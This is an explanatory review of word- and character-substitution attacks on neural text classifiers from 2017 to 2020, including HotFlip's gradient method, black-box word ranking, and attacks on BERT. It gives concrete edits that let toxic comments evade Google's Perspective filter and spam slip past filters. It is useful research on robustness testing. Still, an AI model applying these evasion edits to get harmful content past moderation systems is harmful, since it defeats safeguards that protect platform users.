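# Word and character substitution attacks on neural text classifiers, 2017 to 2020

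## What is a substitution attack on a text classifier?

A substitution attack changes a few characters or words in a text so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a human reader would still classify it correctly. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. Between 2017 and 2020, they published several attacks on neural networks that classify texts such as film reviews and news stories, and found that changing one letter was sometimes enough to cause an error.

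*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates a character substitution attack on a news sentence about the South African township of Soweto, which was marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism". A classifier with four topics to choose from labelled the sentence World news with 57% confidence. When the last letter of "mood" was changed to a capital P, it chose Science/Technology with 95% confidence, though no human reader would think "mooP" made this a science story. The classifier was not very confident in its first label, but in a second example, changing one letter of "opposition" to a capital B moved a story about British politics from 75% World to 94% Business.

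Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the requirement as two conditions. If F is the classifier, X the original text and X′ the altered one, then X′ counts as adversarial when

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε,

where Sim is some measure of how alike the two texts are and ε is a minimum that the attacker sets. The second condition does a lot of work. Anyone can turn "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad movie" and get a different answer, and the different answer is then correct. What the attacker needs is a text whose correct label has stayed put, and Sim is only a stand-in for that.

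### How the target models process text

A text classifier computes a score for each class on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores usually add up to one, so people treat them as confidence. The classifier must first convert the text to numbers, and the models under attack (the target models) do this in different ways.

A word-level long short-term memory network (LSTM) uses a dictionary that maps each known word to a vector, called its embedding. The network processes the vectors in order, updating an internal state at each word, and computes the class scores from the final state. A word-level convolutional neural network (CNN) also starts from word embeddings but slides small filters along the text. In the version that Jin and colleagues attacked, each filter covers three, four or five neighbouring words. The network keeps only the strongest response from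 each filter, so its scores depend more on telling phrases than on whole sentences.

Both designs share a weakness because the dictionary is finite and every word outside it maps to a single symbol, the unknown token. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that a deliberate misspelling such as "Comptuer" therefore hides the word from the model but barely slows a human reader.

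Character-level CNNs have no word dictionary. They represent each character as a row of zeros with a single one at that character's place in the alphabet, and their filters slide over the characters. HotFlip attacked a hybrid of this design and an LSTM, in which character filters build a vector for each word and the LSTM processes those vectors. This model gives a misspelled word its own vector, but the vector can be a poor one. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to the new vector were "moral" and "coral".

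BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is a masked language model, first trained on a large body of text to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their task. BERT keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into sub-word pieces, so a typo usually becomes a few odd pieces rather than an unknown token. Each layer combines information from all the pieces at once. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 12 layers and 110 million parameters and is far larger than their single-layer LSTM.

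### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. HotFlip is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's output. Gao and colleagues consider black-box attacks more realistic because companies tend to run their classifiers on their own servers.

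Most black-box attacks of the period assume that the model returns a score for each class. An attacker who sees the correct class's score drop from 90% to 70% knows that the last edit helped and can build on it. In the hard-label case, the model returns only the predicted class, so the attacker learns nothing from an edit until the prediction changes.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. The two are the same for a sentiment classifier with two classes, but the targeted attack is harder when there are more classes, such as four or fourteen news topics.

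Four measures recur in the results, and a made-up example shows how they are related. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 90 out of 100 test reviews correctly, and each review is 20 words long. The attack runs only on those 90, because the other ten are already misclassified, and for 72 of them it finds an altered version that the classifier mislabels.

- The attack success rate is 72 out of 90, or 80%.
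- The after-attack accuracy is 18 out of 100, or 18%, because only 18 reviews still get the right label.
- The attack changed 216 words in the 72 successful cases, three per review, so the perturbation rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%.
- It called the model 9,900 times for the 90 reviews, which gives a query count of 110 per review.

The first two figures are related, since after-attack accuracy equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). Neither means much without the third, because an attack allowed to rewrite the whole review would succeed every time. Definitions vary slightly between papers. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for instance, plot success against a minimum confidence, so a narrow misclassification may not count.

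Most of the experiments draw on the same few datasets. The lengths below are the averages that Jin and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| MR | Film reviews of about a sentence: positive or negative | 20 |
| IMDB | Full film reviews: positive or negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews: positive or negative | 152 |
| AG's News | News items: World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology | 43 |
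| SNLI | Sentence pairs from image captions: does the second follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 8 |
| MultiNLI | The same question, with pairs from speech, fiction and government reports | 11 |

The number of words changed at a given perturbation rate depends on the length of the text. A rate of 15 per cent is three words in an average MR review and about 32 in an average IMDB review. In SNLI, swapping one word changes an eighth of the average text.

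### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were altering text to evade filters long before anyone attacked a neural network. They broke up suspicious words with punctuation and padded their messages with harmless ones. Researchers began to study the problem formally in the mid-2000s.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and an attacker who knows everything about it. The filter was naive Bayes, a linear method in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence, and a message is classed as spam if the total passes a threshold. The attacker can therefore calculate how far each possible change lowers the total, assign each change a penalty, and look for the set with the smallest combined penalty that gets the message under the threshold. In one scenario the attacker could replace up to 20 words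 with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and 408 after it. This was recognisably a word substitution attack, thirteen years before HotFlip. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the attacker, which missed only 164 messages, but the test favoured the defence because the attacker was still targeting the original filter.

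In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) set out to drop the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker can only test whether a given message gets through, which amounts to hard-label access. He starts with a message that passes and works back toward the spam he wants to send, undoing one change at a time or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. For linear filters that use only the presence or absence of words, and when every change counts equally, they proved that a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

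*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* shows that spammers can get past a filter by padding spam with words typical of legitimate email. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through without any feedback from the filter, and 30 words were enough when the attacker could send it test queries. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them.

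This arithmetic does not carry over directly to a neural network, where the effect of a word depends on the words around it. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) credits Papernot and colleagues with the first adversarial texts for such networks. It repeats an example from their work in which replacing "I" with "Excellent" changed a commercial sentiment service's output from negative to positive. The replacement makes the sentence ungrammatical, and any reader would notice it.

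*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, February 2017), which later papers kept citing, showed that Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is, could be fooled without an algorithm. The researchers used the service's public test page to try edits on nine sample phrases that scored between 79% and 91%. After they doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or put dots and spaces inside the offensive words, all nine scored 20% or lower. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one comment's score from 84% to 20%, and changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. Edits that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could keep a list of them to reuse.

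Hosseini and colleagues edited only nine phrases by hand, so their results do not give a success rate. They also found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings, so an attacker had to try a few. It may be more telling that inserting "not" before "an idiot" lowered the score only from 84% to 73%, which suggests that the score depended heavily on single words and little on what the sentence meant. Perspective's developers have since updated it, but Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found serious gaps with a new set of adversarial test sentences.

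Two papers from later in 2017 attacked neural classifiers whose design the attacker knew. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) mainly attacked a character-level CNN that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. The attacks inserted, misspelled or removed words, and all were targeted. In one entry, misspelling "film" as "flim", a common typo, was enough to change the prediction from Film with 99.6% confidence to Company with 99.0% confidence.

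The attack finds the words to edit by using gradients or, in the black-box version, by blanking out each word in turn and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. This takes 70 queries for a 70-word entry on a television series. Blanking "television" lowered confidence in the correct class by 42.2 percentage points and blanking "British" lowered it by 26.9, so those were the words to edit. This is an early form of word importance ranking, and most later black-box attacks use some version of it.

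The rest of the method was done by hand. Some of the inserted text was what Liang and colleagues call "forged facts", such as an invented film appearance for a light aircraft. Making one adversarial example took about 15 minutes, and they report 26. In a test with 23 students, accuracy was 94.8% on altered texts and 94.2% on originals, and only 12 of the 240 places that the students marked as tampered with had been altered. These results are good evidence that the topic stayed clear and the edits were hard to spot, but weaker evidence that the meaning survived, because a false sentence about an aircraft adds a claim to the text without changing its topic.

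Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the process and tested it on a CNN with IMDB reviews and a Twitter dataset. Their program ranks words by how much removing each one lowers the probability of the correct class (for long texts, it estimates this from gradients). It then changes words in that order until the predicted label changes. If a word is an adverb and has a large effect on that probability, the program deletes it. Otherwise, it looks for the candidate that lowers the probability most among synonyms, typos that are also real words, and keywords whose sentiment depends on the film's genre ("hilarious" is positive in a review of a comedy but negative in a review of a horror film). If the candidate is an adverb and the original word is an adjective, the program inserts the adverb before the adjective; otherwise, it replaces the original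 word with the candidate.

The attack's weakness is its choice of candidates. Its list of permitted typos for "good" includes "god", and a reader would notice "the movie was god". But DeepWordBug and TextFooler build on the same procedure of ranking the words, collecting candidates and changing words greedily until the prediction flips. Much of the later research is a debate over which candidates to allow and how to search among them.

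### The main attacks, 2017 to 2020

- December 2017: HotFlip uses gradients to choose character changes in a white-box setting.
- January 2018: DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, misspells the most important words with black-box access only.
- April 2018: the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues evolves combinations of near-synonym swaps.
- December 2018: *TextBugger* (2018) mixes misspellings with word swaps and takes on commercial services.
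- July 2019: PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) ranks WordNet synonym swaps by the importance of the word and the effect of the swap.
- July 2019: TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, adds part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks and attacks BERT.
- April 2020: BERT-Attack uses BERT itself to propose the replacement words.

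## Why can image attacks not simply be applied to text?

Well before 2017, researchers could fool image classifiers quickly and reliably, usually by changing thousands of pixel values by a tiny amount each. These attacks can't be applied directly to text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

### How an image attack works

An image classifier receives a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct label falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each one.

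Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, so every value moves up or down by exactly ε. In their best-known example, an ε of 0.007 made the image classifier GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon. A change of that size is about the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

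Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a linear model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results to get a score. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score shifts by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.03. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same thing to happen.

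The method is quick but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its designers wanted speed and did not aim for the smallest possible change. Projected gradient descent is the stronger version, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))).

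L is the loss again, and α is a step size, usually smaller than ε. Π is projection, which moves the attack back to the nearest permitted image if a step leaves the permitted set. When no value may differ from the original by more than ε, projection means clipping any value that exceeds this limit. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that one run does nearly as well as any other.

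The permitted set depends on how the attacker measures change. Gao and colleagues list three measures from the image literature:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- L0 is the number of values that changed at all.

Changing 10,000 values by 0.01 each gives an L∞ of 0.01, an L2 of 1 and an L0 of 10,000. Changing one value by 1 makes all three equal to 1. A limit on L∞ therefore permits small changes to every value, while a limit on L0 permits large changes to a few.

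### A small step lands on no word

A word-level model receives each word as the equivalent of a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the dictionary. A small step from "good" toward "bad" would give, for example, 0.993 of "good" and 0.007 of "bad", which doesn't correspond to any word. Pixel values are also discrete, since an 8-bit image allows only 256 levels, but unlike dictionary entries they are ordered, and rounding to the nearest level changes little.

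Word embeddings do not remove the problem. They place words in a continuous space, but a dictionary of 10,000 words occupies only 10,000 points in it, and a small change to any word's vector produces a vector that matches no word.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) goes too far in saying that one cannot compute the gradient with respect to the input words at all. HotFlip had already used such gradients to estimate which replacement would raise the loss most. However, an attacker cannot follow the gradient for a short distance and stop there.

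### No distance plays the part of the pixel budget

Image attackers can set a maximum distance ε from the original image and be fairly sure that any image within that distance still looks like the original. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or sentences.

The obvious ways to measure how much a text has changed all have flaws. Wang and colleagues point out that counting changed words (L0) treats all replacements alike, although one new word may be close to the original in meaning and another its opposite. They add that L∞ is hard to compute when an altered word is missing from the dictionary and so has no vector. Gao and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of character edits that turns one text into the other. This suits misspellings but doesn't track meaning, since it takes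 one edit to get from "now worth seeing" to "not worth seeing" and five to get from "film" to "movie".

A small distance between two words' embeddings does not guarantee that the words mean the same thing. Related words tend to have similar vectors, but so can words with opposite meanings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, listed the nearest neighbours of "good" in an ordinary sentiment classifier and found "bad" in third place, behind "great" and "decent". They had pretrained the model to predict words in running text, where "good" and "bad" fit many of the same sentences.

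### Every edit is visible, and one can change the correct label

Image attacks rely on small changes to many pixels going unnoticed, but a reader can see any change to a text. This is Alzantot and colleagues' main objection to using image methods on text. Some image attacks also make visible changes. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, used an ε of 0.25 on images of handwritten digits and claimed only that people could still read the digits without difficulty. But only the image attacker has the option of making changes too small to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) adds that a spelling or grammar checker may catch or correct an edit before the text reaches the model.

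Text attackers therefore settle for a different standard. According to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), they typically require that the meaning stay the same and accept that the reader will see the change. This requirement also prevents them from adding up thousands of tiny shifts. Replacing every word in a 20-word film review would produce a different review, so the attack has to rely on a few large changes.

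A small enough limit on pixel changes keeps an image looking the same, so its label stays correct. In text, even a limit of one word, the smallest possible for a word-level attack, allows an attack to replace "good" with "bad". This swap sharply raises the loss on a positive review, so an attack that only maximises loss will tend to choose swaps that change the review's meaning.

Text attacks therefore add constraints, which are tests that an altered text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original. These replace the limit ε used in image attacks, but they give much less certainty that the meaning is unchanged.

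### The search becomes combinatorial

An attacker who has a list of permitted replacements must still choose among their combinations. Suppose a sentence has ten words and each has eight candidate replacements, the number of neighbours that Alzantot and colleagues start from. Counting the original word, each position has nine options, so the attack's search space contains 9¹⁰ texts, or about 3.5 billion. Trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take 40 days.

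Limiting the number of changed words helps a great deal with short texts. If only two of ten words may change, 2,960 altered versions remain, and a program can try them all. The limit is not enough for longer texts, because a 100-word review in which 20 words may change has more than 10³⁸ versions.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) treats an attack as a search for the best combination of word substitutions. No shortcut is guaranteed to find that combination in general, because two substitutions may fool the classifier together when neither has much effect alone. Most attacks search greedily, making the most useful change first and then looking for the next.

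Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give some theoretical support for greedy search. They proved that, for some popular neural text classifiers and under simplifying assumptions, the attacker's objective has diminishing returns, meaning that a given replacement adds less the more replacements the text already contains. Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, and 63% of the best value may not be enough to change the prediction.

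### Moving a vector and finding a real word

One early way round the problem was to use the gradient on the embeddings and then return to the dictionary. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried this on an LSTM that classified film reviews. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with a vector of 128 numbers. The attack repeats four steps until the predicted class changes:

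1. Pick a word in the review.
2. Compute how the output for the current class depends on each of the 128 numbers in the word's vector, and keep only the signs.
3. Search the dictionary for the word that lies most nearly in the direction that lowers that output, again comparing only signs.
4. Put that word in place of the original.

Gao and colleagues describe the method as moving the vector and projecting it to the nearest word vector. But the published algorithm compares only directions and ignores distance, so the new word can be far from the old one. The match in direction is also approximate. If the signs were random, the best of 10,000 words would match the desired direction on only about two thirds of the 128 numbers.

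The attack made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The LSTM had classified them all correctly beforehand, but its accuracy on unseen reviews was only 78.21%, so it was not a strong target. More importantly, the procedure does not check grammar or meaning, which is how it came to replace "I" with "Excellent". Alzantot and colleagues call the results incoherent. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm inserts highly positive words, and they left grammar to future work.

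*Elephant in the Room* (2020) describes several other attacks, from 2018, that did project to the nearest real word after adding gradient noise to the embeddings, as the fast gradient sign method does to pixels. Step size is a problem because a short step leaves the original word nearest, so the text does not change, while a long step changes many words at once, and the replacements may have little to do with the originals. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) objects that the method replaces every word regardless of its importance and produces "word-salad outputs".

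A later variant replaces words one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable, but that brings back the search that the projection was supposed to avoid. Researchers have since tried better ways to turn altered vectors back into words. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025), which attacks search systems rather than classifiers, trains a separate network to do this.

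### Changing the embeddings without producing a text

Miyato and colleagues gave up on producing a text at all. They join the embeddings of all the words in a review into one long vector s and add

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s).

Here p(y | s) is the model's probability for the correct label. The formula gives a step of length ε in the direction that lowers this probability fastest. The L2 budget ε covers the whole review, and every word's vector may move. The researchers first put the embeddings on a fixed scale, because otherwise the model could make the noise irrelevant by learning very large vectors.

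The altered vectors do not correspond to words, so an attacker who can only submit text cannot use them. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method only as a way to train better classifiers. At each training step, the model must classify both the original and the altered vectors correctly. On IMDB, this lowered the error rate on unaltered reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise lowered it only to 7.20%. A variant that trains the model to keep its output steady when the vectors are altered, and so can also learn from unlabelled reviews, reached 5.91%. The original method also moved "bad" from third to nineteenth place among the neighbours of "good", and the variant moved it to twenty-first.

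*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) tried to make the noise readable by allowing each vector to move only toward a neighbouring word. This shows which word the model is sensitive to, but the vector still does not reach that word.

Both approaches are still used. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, divides gradient methods into those that swap discrete tokens, such as HotFlip, and those that relax the text into continuous values. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies relaxation to FinBERT, a classifier of financial text. It represents each position as a weighted mixture of all 30,522 vocabulary entries, with a weight of about 0.99994 on the original token, so that derivatives exist. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes optimisation over discrete tokens as a central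 difficulty of attacking text.

### What carries over from images

The objective of an image attack applies to text almost unchanged. Mądry and colleagues describe an attack as finding the permitted input with the highest loss, and this description still works when the permitted inputs are a finite list of texts rather than a continuous region. A black-box attacker can use the class scores in place of the loss.

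L0 distance also carries over to text, although it does not account for meaning, because it counts edits and a text attacker must keep those few. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a text with at most r character flips as lying within an L0 distance of r from the original. *TextHacker* (2022) similarly defines its search space by limiting the number of changed words.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss transfer between image models with different designs or training data, and Gao and colleagues found it with misspelled texts. An attacker who cannot query the target model freely can therefore build a similar model, attack that, and submit the resulting inputs to the target.

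| | Image attacks | Text attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values, nearly continuous | Characters or words from a finite list |
| Smallest edit | One brightness level in one pixel | One character or one word |
| Usual budget | L∞ or L2, sometimes L0 | Number of edits (L0), plus constraints on similarity |
| Visibility | Often invisible | Always visible |
| Correct label | Safe if the budget is small enough | One edit can change it |
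| Role of the gradient | Gives a step to take on all pixels at once | At most, helps choose among possible edits |
| Search | Repeated small steps, with projection | Choice of positions and replacements, often greedy |
| Transfer between models | Common | Also reported |

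## How does HotFlip use gradients to choose which character to change?

HotFlip uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input text to estimate how much each possible one-character change would raise the loss. It then makes the change with the highest estimate. Because HotFlip uses the gradient only to rank a finite list of edits, the result is always a real text.

### A letter swap as a vector

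A character-level model represents each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1. Replacing letter a with letter b changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues write this flip as a vector v that covers the whole text, with −1 in the entry for a, +1 in the entry for b, and zeros everywhere else. Adding v to the original input x gives the altered text.

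One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the loss J with respect to every entry, including the entries that are currently 0. The derivative for an absent letter measures how fast the loss would rise if the attacker could add a little of that letter. Multiplying the gradient by v gives a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line starting at the current text:

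J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

Both derivatives are taken at the position where the letter changes, one for the new letter and one for the old. All the other terms are zero because v is zero there. HotFlip subtracts the old letter's derivative from the new letter's for every position and every possible new letter, then selects the change with the largest difference.

The table below shows how this works for two positions in the word "mood" from the Soweto sentence, using a four-letter alphabet and invented derivatives.

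| Letter | First position (now "m") | Last position (now "d") |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| n | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| P | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The highest derivative is 1.6, for a "P" in the first position. But the "m" already there has a derivative of 0.9, so the swap gains only 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. Replacing the "d" in the last position with "P" gains 1.3 − (−0.4) = 1.7, more than any other swap, and produces "mooP". For comparison, the real flip lowered the correct class's probability from 57% to 5% or less. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it rose by at least 2.4.

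The second-best swap in the last position would have produced "moon". In their main experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if the new word was not in the vocabulary, because changing one real word to another is more likely to alter the meaning.

### Insertions and deletions

The model has a fixed number of character slots for each word and fills the unused ones with padding, so HotFlip can treat insertions and deletions as chains of flips. Inserting an exclamation mark into "past" to make "pas!t" takes two flips, because the fourth slot changes from "t" to "!" and the fifth from padding to "t". Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five, because the remaining four letters each move one slot to the left and the last slot becomes padding. HotFlip adds the estimates for the individual flips to get the estimate for the whole edit.

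A long chain of flips has more terms to add up, so it could have the highest total simply because it is long. To prevent this, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each total by the length of the edit's vector. One flip has a length of √(1² + 1²) = √2, and N flips have a length of √(2N). As an invented example, suppose the deletion in "ships" had an estimated total of 3.0 and the best single flip had 1.7. The deletion would score 3.0/√10, or 0.95, and the flip would score 1.7/√2, or 1.20, so HotFlip would choose the flip.

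This correction is somewhat arbitrary, since a reader sees one edit either way. It also penalizes insertions and deletions near the start of a long word, which shift the most letters. That may be one reason HotFlip chose a flip about 80% of the time in the experiments. Otherwise, it chose deletions twice as often as insertions.

### Searching for a combination of edits

HotFlip usually needs several edits, and after each one it computes a new gradient, because the old derivatives described a different text. It scores a sequence of three changes as

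∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃,

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after the first change and x₂ is the text after the first two.

At each step, HotFlip's beam search applies one more edit to each of the b best texts so far and keeps the b best results, whereas a greedy search would keep only the best one. An edit that looks second-best at first can therefore still end up in the final text.

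With a beam width of b and a budget of r edits, the beam search needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible edit would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, because the model would have to run on every combination of the L positions and the |V| letters of the alphabet, for each text in the beam at each step.

To attack a 200-character news item with an alphabet of 96 characters, a beam width of 10 and a budget of 20 edits, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Testing every substitution exactly would need about 3.84 million forward passes. At 1,000 passes a second, HotFlip would take less than half a second and exact testing more than an hour. Speed mattered to Ebrahimi and colleagues because they also wanted to generate adversarial examples during training as a defence.

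### Where the estimate goes wrong

A derivative describes very small changes, but a flip moves an entry all the way from 0 to 1, so HotFlip's estimate can be wrong. Suppose the input could move gradually from "mood" to "mooP", and the loss changed by 1.7t − 1.5t² after a fraction t of the way (another invented formula). HotFlip's estimate is the slope at the start, 1.7. But the loss peaks a little past halfway, at a point the attacker cannot use because it corresponds to no text, and then falls. The complete flip raises the loss by only 0.2.

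Neural networks are nonlinear in many places, which can make HotFlip's gradient estimate wrong. For example, each character filter in its target model passes on only its strongest response, so the weaker responses don't affect the gradient. A new letter could make a weak response the strongest, but the estimate would not include that effect.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured how accurately the gradient estimate ranks sub-word tokens in an attack on a search model. The top-ranked token was actually the best one only 9% of the time, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time. That is very good for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and it suggests that the gradient is more useful for shortlisting candidates than for picking the final one. The figures may be different for single characters.

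Many later attacks use the gradient in this way. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) tested a version called HotFlip+, which uses the gradient to discard most flips and then runs the model on many of the rest. Against a classifier of toxic comments, HotFlip+ needed an average of 3.2 flips per comment, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 10, but took almost three times as long. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), an attack on search systems, keeps ten candidates for each position and scores them exactly, because the replacement with the best estimate may not be the best one.

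HotFlip also works less well when the gradients are misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows this with a sentiment classifier modified so that its gradients exaggerate the importance of the first word. HotFlip changed 31.7% of the original classifier's predictions by replacing a single token. Against the modified classifier, it typically began by replacing the first word, which had little effect, and needed a second replacement to change a similar share.

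### The attack on AG's News

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a hybrid of a character-level CNN and a two-layer LSTM, trained on 120,000 items from AG's News. The attack used a beam size of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters in each item. The researchers ran it on a tenth of the 7,600 test items and counted an attack as successful only if the model reached a given confidence in the wrong class.

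HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the items even when the required confidence was 0.9. At a required confidence of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character item. "MooP" is therefore an unusually easy case, and an average altered item has several visible typos. In a separate test on the full test set, with flips only and no minimum confidence, HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of the items.

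Greedy search did worse than beam search, especially when the required confidence was high. HotFlip also had a clearly higher success rate than an attacker who could not see the model's parameters and tried random character changes, keeping those that helped. Random edits are a weak baseline, however, because a black-box attacker could first find out which words matter and edit only those, as Liang and colleagues had already done.

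Gil and colleagues report a similar comparison on their toxicity classifier. HotFlip with a beam of 5 needed an average of 4.6 flips to change the prediction, while random flipping needed 56.0. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities, which take many flips to hide. Without those comments, the averages were 2.18 for HotFlip and 24.57 for random flipping.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that character-level models are fragile because they give every string its own vector, which crowds the vector space. A small change to a word can then move its vector near that of an unrelated word, as when "loral" ended up near "moral".

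### Replacing whole words

HotFlip can also attack a word-level model, whose one-hot vectors have an entry for each word in the dictionary. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a CNN trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. To protect the meaning, they added three constraints:

- The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
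- Both words must be the same part of speech.
- The original word must not be a stop word (a very common word such as "the"), and the replacement must not be another form of the same word.

HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two word swaps, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. In one, changing "good" to "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse" made the model classify this negative review as positive. "Terrific" is stronger praise for the title, but the sentence is just as critical of the film, so the model apparently gave too much weight to a single positive word.

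Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples pose less of a threat to word-level models. But few word swaps could meet their constraints, so a low success rate does not show that the model was robust. The constraints also did not guarantee that a swap would preserve meaning. In one example, HotFlip replaced "exudes" with "infuses" in a remark about an actor's lack of charm, which made the sentence awkward at best.

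*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients only to decide which words of a tweet to change. It ranks the words by their gradients, then looks for replacements as TextFooler does.

### Training a second network to imitate the attack

HotFlip has to repeat its search for every text and needs access to the target model's parameters. Gil and colleagues tried to remove both limitations by training another network to predict which flips HotFlip would make. They trained their own toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussions, then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the predicted probability of toxicity fell below 0.15. Each flip gave them a training example containing the comment before the flip, the position of the changed character and the new character. The second network, a bidirectional LSTM, learned to predict the position and the new character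 from the comment alone.

The best version of this network, DistFlip+, needed an average of 5.05 flips per comment, slightly more than ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 5 or 10, but its attack was 19 to 39 times faster. Its training data came from HotFlip+, the slower version that checks its candidates, so the network learned from the results of a slower search without having to run one.

The researchers then used DistFlip+ to change characters in 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, and sent the altered comments to Perspective. Perspective's average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67 after about five flips per comment. In one comment, changing "die" to "dke" lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.32.

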